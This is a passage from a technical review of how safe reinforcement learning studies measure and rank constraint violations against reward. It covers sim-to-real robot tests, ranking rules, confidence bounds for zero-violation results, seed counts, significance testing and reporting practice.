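Simulation experiments measured how adding constraints changed the robot's behaviour. The pose score is 1 for a perfectly upright final pose, and each number is an average over ten runs.

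| Constraints used in training | Pose score | Share of the task with body contact | Highest joint speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 |
| Body contact added | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 |
| Joint speed added | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Final tilt added | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 |

Each safety constraint improved the behaviour it targeted but sometimes worsened another. After the researchers added the constraint on body contact, contact became rarer but the highest joint speed almost tripled. Limiting joint speed then made contact more frequent. The final policy kept the average highest speed below 2 radians per second, but the robot's body still touched the floor for 0.6 per cent of the task, and the constraint was zero contact. The pose score fell slightly with each added constraint.

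Ishihara and colleagues then ran the final policy on the physical robot without further training. It stood up from all 19 starting poses, including nine harder ones that they had not used in the simulated tests. This is good evidence that the skill transferred. However, they report no measurements from the physical robot for the limits on contact and joint speed, and a robot can touch the floor with its body on the way to standing up successfully.

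Counting violations on the physical robot would require different instruments for the two limits. The policy's inputs include joint speeds, which could reveal a joint moving too fast, but the policy also uses these readings to control the robot, so they would not provide an independent check. The inputs contain no direct measurement of contact between body and floor, so counting contacts would require an addition such as video or a pressure sensor. Even if such instruments had found no violation in 19 independent trials, the true violation rate could be as high as 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

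Fan and colleagues came closer to a direct test, since they altered the observations of a physical robot and counted its violations. They counted every step after the robot left the track as a violation, so their results cannot be compared directly with a per-step rate from a simulator that ends the episode at that point. A fair comparison would use the same policy, observation errors and counting rule in both settings. If an independent instrument also tracked the physical robot, researchers could tell whether a difference between the two rates came from the robot's behaviour or its sensors.

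## How studies rank methods on two metrics, and how certain the rankings are

The method with the lowest violation rate often doesn't have the highest reward, so choosing the best method requires a rule for weighing the two metrics. Researchers use several rules, which can lead to different choices from the same results. Many studies also train each method only a few times, so their rankings can be due to chance.

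### Three methods and several winners

Suppose a researcher tests three methods for 100 episodes each. The budget is 5 violating steps per episode, and each method's return does not vary between episodes. An agent trained without the constraint has a return of 100 and 45 violating steps per episode.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Episodes with a violation | Episodes that reach the goal | Feasible reward, $F_{\text{zero}}$ |
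|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Moderate | 60 | 4 | 20 | 70 | 48 |
| Bold | 90 | 20 | 40 | 95 | 54 |

Each method wins under at least one rule:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest return within the budget | Moderate |
| Lowest cost with at least 30% of the unconstrained return | Cautious |
| Best weighted score over the widest range of weights | Bold |
| Most successes per violation | Cautious |
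| No other method better on both return and cost | All three |
| Highest feasible reward, with violating episodes counted as zero | Bold |

### Safety first, then return

For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. Among agents that satisfy it, one beats another only if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate over training, and is no worse on the other metric. If the cost rates in the example have the same order as the final costs, Cautious and Moderate tie.

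*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of fast simulated test tasks, uses a simpler ranking rule. The method with the highest return among those with a cost below 25 wins the task.

The argument for putting safety first is that the budget already specifies how much safety the task needs. Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer.

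However, the winner depends on the budget. With a budget of 3 instead of 5, Cautious would win the example, and with a budget of 20, Bold would. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that a positive budget mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that researchers tune. When they raised the budget for existing methods from 0 to 15, the methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. But they accept budgets for costs such as wear or battery use, where a small amount does no serious harm.

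A strict cut-off also exaggerates small differences. A method with a measured cost of 5.1 ranks below one with 4.9, even if repeating the test could reverse their order. Ray and colleagues allow for this when they average over tasks by accepting a violation score "within noise of zero".

A count of wins doesn't show how a method performs in the tasks it loses. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, a penalty method called P3O had the most wins, 8 out of 24, but exceeded the cost limit in 29 per cent of tasks. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96 per cent of tasks but won only two, the same number as plain PPO, which ignores costs.

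A study that sets no cost limit can use another method's cost as the cut-off. Papadopoulos and Vouros treat any method that is less safe than their baseline as invalid. This shows whether a method improves on the baseline, but if the baseline is dangerous, a method can pass and still be dangerous.

### Safest above a minimum reward

A robot that never moves may have no violations, so a ranking by safety alone could put it first. In their tests with corrupted observations, Liu, Guo and colleagues highlight the two agents with the lowest cost and use reward to break ties. They exclude any agent whose return without observation errors is below 30 per cent of the standard agent's. One excluded agent in Drone-Run had zero cost under all three attacks in the main results, but its return without observation errors was 0.3, compared with 346 for the standard agent.

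The 30 per cent minimum is arbitrary and can decide the winner. In Drone-Circle, the safest agent under errors chosen to raise the cost had a cost of 0.9 and earned 44 per cent of the standard return. A minimum of 50 per cent would exclude it, and the winner would be an agent with a cost of 6.8, over the budget of 5. In the example, the same change would replace Cautious with Moderate as the winner.

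Researchers can make the minimum return less arbitrary by basing it on what the task requires and choosing it before they see the results. They should also apply it to the return under noise, because an agent can pass the minimum with perfect sensors and achieve almost nothing with noisy ones.

### Combined scores

Tasks differ in how much reward and cost an agent can collect, so averaging over them requires a common scale. Ray and colleagues divide each agent's results by those of plain PPO on the same task:

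$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)} .$$

Here $\bar J_r$ is the normalised return and $\bar M_c$ is the normalised excess over the budget $d$. If the unconstrained agent in the example is plain PPO, Bold has a normalised return of 0.9 and a normalised excess of $15/40=0.375$. The excess cannot be negative, so staying far below budget in one task does not offset a violation in another.

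Averaged over the 18 Safety Gym tasks, the results were as follows.

| Method | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a slightly higher cost rate, so neither beats the other under the Safety Gym rule.

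The excess score depends on how far plain PPO exceeds the budget. If PPO exceeds it by only 0.1, an agent that exceeds it by 1 has a score of 10. If PPO stays within budget, the same agent has a score of a million, which would dominate the average over all tasks. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out tasks in which PPO does not clearly exceed the budget.

A weighted score combines both metrics into one number. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, use one for nine industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power generators. They first remove every method that another beats on both reward and violations, then calculate

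$$S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are reward and violation scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on reward. They try 101 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, and the method that wins at the most weights is the best performer.

In the example, when each metric is scaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, Bold wins at 43 weights, Cautious at 34 and Moderate at 24. Bold comes first even though its cost is four times the budget. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that scaling can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high rewards. They also plot the score at every weight, so a reader who cares mainly about safety can look only at the low values of $\alpha$.

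### Successes per violation

The ratio of successes to violations is easy to understand, like a count of deliveries per accident. In the example, Moderate has 3.5 successes per violating episode and Bold has 2.4. Cautious has 30 successes and no violations, so its ratio is infinite, as it would be after a single success.

Counting violations per success instead gives 0 for Cautious, 0.29 for Moderate and 0.42 for Bold, but this ratio is undefined for an agent that never succeeds. Neither ratio measures how much a method achieves, because 3 successes with 1 violation give the same result as 75 successes with 25. Successes per violation is also unstable when violations are rare. One violation would give Cautious a ratio of 30, and a second would halve it.

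### The frontier of undominated methods

A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. This rule doesn't require deciding how much reward a violation is worth, but it often leaves several methods on the frontier. A robot that never moves is usually on the frontier if no other method is as safe. In the tests by Ramanujam and colleagues, TRPO-Lagrangian was on the frontier in seven environments but within budget in only five.

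The frontier is more informative if researchers test each method at several settings. Wagner and colleagues varied how strongly each training update had to reduce cost. Their results lay close to a straight line from safer policies to more rewarding ones, and most of the other methods fell below that line or had negative reward. Testing several settings can also show that methods are equivalent, as in the Craftax study, where four training methods shared one frontier. If that study had tested each method at only one setting, any differences between them would mainly have reflected the choice of settings.

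Another option is to compare violations at equal return. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) groups results by return and compares the share of unsafe episodes within each group. On a pole-balancing task, its method had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost every comparison near the highest return of about 500.

### Feasible reward alone

If episodes with a violation count as zero, feasible reward penalises both methods that often violate constraints and methods that do little. Wagner and colleagues call this measure "safe reward" and report it alongside the share of episodes without a violation.

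Used alone, safe reward lets a high return make up for frequent violations. Bold could break the limit in 55 per cent of its episodes and still score $0.45\times90=40.5$, which is more than Cautious. In a speed-limit task with the Hopper robot, Wagner and colleagues found that a method called CUP had the highest safe reward, 1,000, although it broke the limit in 28 per cent of episodes. Another method, FOCOPS, scored 970 with no violations. They mark the best safe reward only among methods that are safe in at least half of their episodes, which still includes CUP.

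A study can correct for this by giving each violating episode a score of $-L$ instead of zero, where $L$ is the harm. In the example, Bold wins if $L$ is below 30, Moderate between 30 and 40, and Cautious above 40. The researcher then has to estimate the harm, just as they would to set a budget or a weight.

### What a test without violations can show

A measured violation rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $v$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound of

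$$v_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a method has no violations in 50 episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. With none in 100 episodes, the upper bound is 3.0 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

Small differences between low violation rates are weak evidence that one method is safer than another. In the benchmark's Ant task, VICRL had a violation rate of 2 per cent and the other three methods had no violations. If two equally safe methods each ran for 100 episodes and had two violations in total, both violations would come from the same method about half the time.

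High violation rates also make the mean return of the clean episodes uncertain. At a rate of 88 per cent, about 12 of 100 episodes are clean. For the same spread of returns, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about three times as wide as with 100 clean episodes. Another test of the same policy could also produce 6 or 18 clean episodes instead of 12.

### Why more episodes do not replace more training runs

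Training depends on random choices, such as the network's starting values and the actions the agent tries. A random seed fixes these choices, and different seeds can produce policies with very different violation rates. Testing one policy for longer shows more about that policy but little about the policies the method would produce with other seeds.

Suppose a method produces a perfectly safe policy in 80 per cent of training runs and a policy that breaks the limit in half its episodes in the other 20 per cent. The method's average violation rate is 10 per cent. A researcher who trains it once and tests that policy for 100 episodes will probably see no violations and conclude that the rate is below 3 per cent.

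With $S$ training runs and $E$ test episodes per run, the standard error of the average violation rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,E}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the true rate varies between runs and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ measures the randomness between episodes of the same policy. In the example, five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 9.0 percentage points. Testing each policy for 1,000 episodes reduces it only to 8.9, while training 20 policies and testing each for 100 episodes reduces it to 4.5. Treating the original 500 episodes as independent would give 1.3 points, about a seventh of the true error.

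Five training runs that all produce safe policies are weak evidence that a method is safe because, by the same formula as for episodes, up to 45 per cent of its runs could still produce an unsafe policy.

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of adding seeds by training every method 20 times on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score was about ±90 per cent of the mean. It shrank to ±40 per cent with three seeds and ±22 per cent with five, and further seeds narrowed it only slightly. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30 per cent with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs had similar scores by chance.

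More seeds don't make a comparison fair if some methods are poorly tuned. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one general PPO setting on a task in which a robot pushes a block, the rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS.

### The benchmark's significance tests

The ICRL benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues marks results that differ significantly from VICRL's. For each seed, the researchers compared one policy from each method over 100 runs using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. They then averaged the p-values over the seeds. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

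Each test compares two particular policies, not the methods that produced them. Suppose one method is safer than VICRL in three seeds and less safe in two, and each test has a p-value of 0.001. The average p-value is also 0.001, although neither method is consistently safer. Averaging can also hide a difference. If four seeds have a p-value of 0.001 and one has 0.6, the average is 0.12.

To compare the methods themselves, researchers need one result per training run. A signed-rank test on five pairs of runs cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so they need at least six pairs to get below 0.05. With the three seeds listed for the highway tasks, the minimum is 0.25. A rank-sum test, which does not pair the runs, can reach 0.008 with five runs per method.

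The published p-values have other problems. In Half-Cheetah, the benchmark marks BC2L's violation rate as significantly higher than VICRL's, but the p-value is 0.079. In Walker, GACL and BC2L both have a violation rate of zero, compared with 7 per cent for VICRL, so their p-values should be about the same, but they are 0.077 and 0.00000012. If only about 7 of 100 pairs differ, the p-value cannot be far below 0.01, so the smaller figure is almost certainly wrong.

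GACL's apparent safety advantage over VICRL on the highway speed task is also uncertain, because the averaged p-value was 0.28.

### What smoothed and averaged curves hide

Researchers usually smooth training curves by averaging over recent episodes. If an agent breaks the limit in ten episodes in a row and is safe before and after, the violation rate averaged over 50 episodes peaks at 20 per cent. Smoothing also makes the violations seem to last longer than they did.

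Averaging over training runs can hide instability too. Suppose two runs each alternate between violation rates of 0 and 40 per cent, with one high whenever the other is low. Their average is a flat line at 20 per cent, a rate that neither run has. A shaded band of one standard deviation around the mean can also leave out the worst run. If four runs have a rate of zero and the fifth has 50 per cent, the mean is 10 per cent and the band reaches only 32 per cent.

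OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses two measures that show more of this variation. "Extremes" is the largest constraint violation during training, and "Distributions" is how often the cost stays below the limit. In its case study, PPO-Lagrangian had large extremes and often exceeded the limit. Extremes were much smaller for a version that adjusts the penalty weight with a PID controller, which also responds to past errors and how fast the error is changing.

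However, the case study's plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may represent the most dangerous episodes. For example, if 99.5 per cent of episodes have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 200, the cut-off is about 51, so the plot would show a maximum of 10 instead of 200. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of episodes, so a fair comparison requires training runs of equal length.

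Neither measure shows whether violations occur in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps to measure this. Ten violating steps in a row count as 10 and ten isolated ones count as 1, although the total cost is the same.

### What recent papers report

According to Tomilin and colleagues, experiments most often limit expected total cost. Papers that use this constraint typically report mean return and mean cost over several seeds, often with a cost limit of 25, but the amount of testing behind each number varies. The table shows four examples, and its last column gives the 95 per cent upper bound on one policy's violation rate if no violations occur in testing.

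| Work | Training runs per method | Episodes per run | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAPSULE* | 5 | 10 | 26% |
| Wagner and colleagues | 5 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 2.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

*CAPSULE* (2026) tests each policy after every training update on only ten episodes, which gives a rough estimate of its performance. It plots violations next to reward, which shows that a Lagrangian method earned more reward in the Hopper task because it violated the limits. Wagner and colleagues average results over the last 50 training episodes, during which the policy may still be changing.

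*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports confidence intervals across training runs and the lowest safety rate of any run. The proof that its method is safe covers situations the tests may have missed, but it assumes an exact model of the machine.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) highlights the method with the highest interquartile mean return among those within the cost limit. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so one lucky run has little effect on it. It would be a poor choice for violations because it could leave out the most dangerous run. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses 1,000 samples to calculate upper bounds on the probability of a violation and compares these bounds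 with the actual probability.

### What a study with noisy observations should state

To make its two curves interpretable, a study should state:

- whether the noise affects the policy's input, the violation record or the cost used in training, and whether it is present in training, testing or both;
- the size and distribution of the noise, how long errors persist, and how large they are compared with the distance to the limit;
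- whether the violation record comes from the exact state or an instrument, and how often that instrument misses violations or raises false alarms;
- whether the violation rate is per episode or per step, how long episodes last, and how the study treats episodes that end early;
- which version of feasible reward it uses, and how many clean episodes there were;
- the number of training runs and test episodes, the result of each run, and any smoothing or removal of outliers;
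- the results of the same policies without noise;
- the ranking rule, with its budget, minimum reward or weights, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results.
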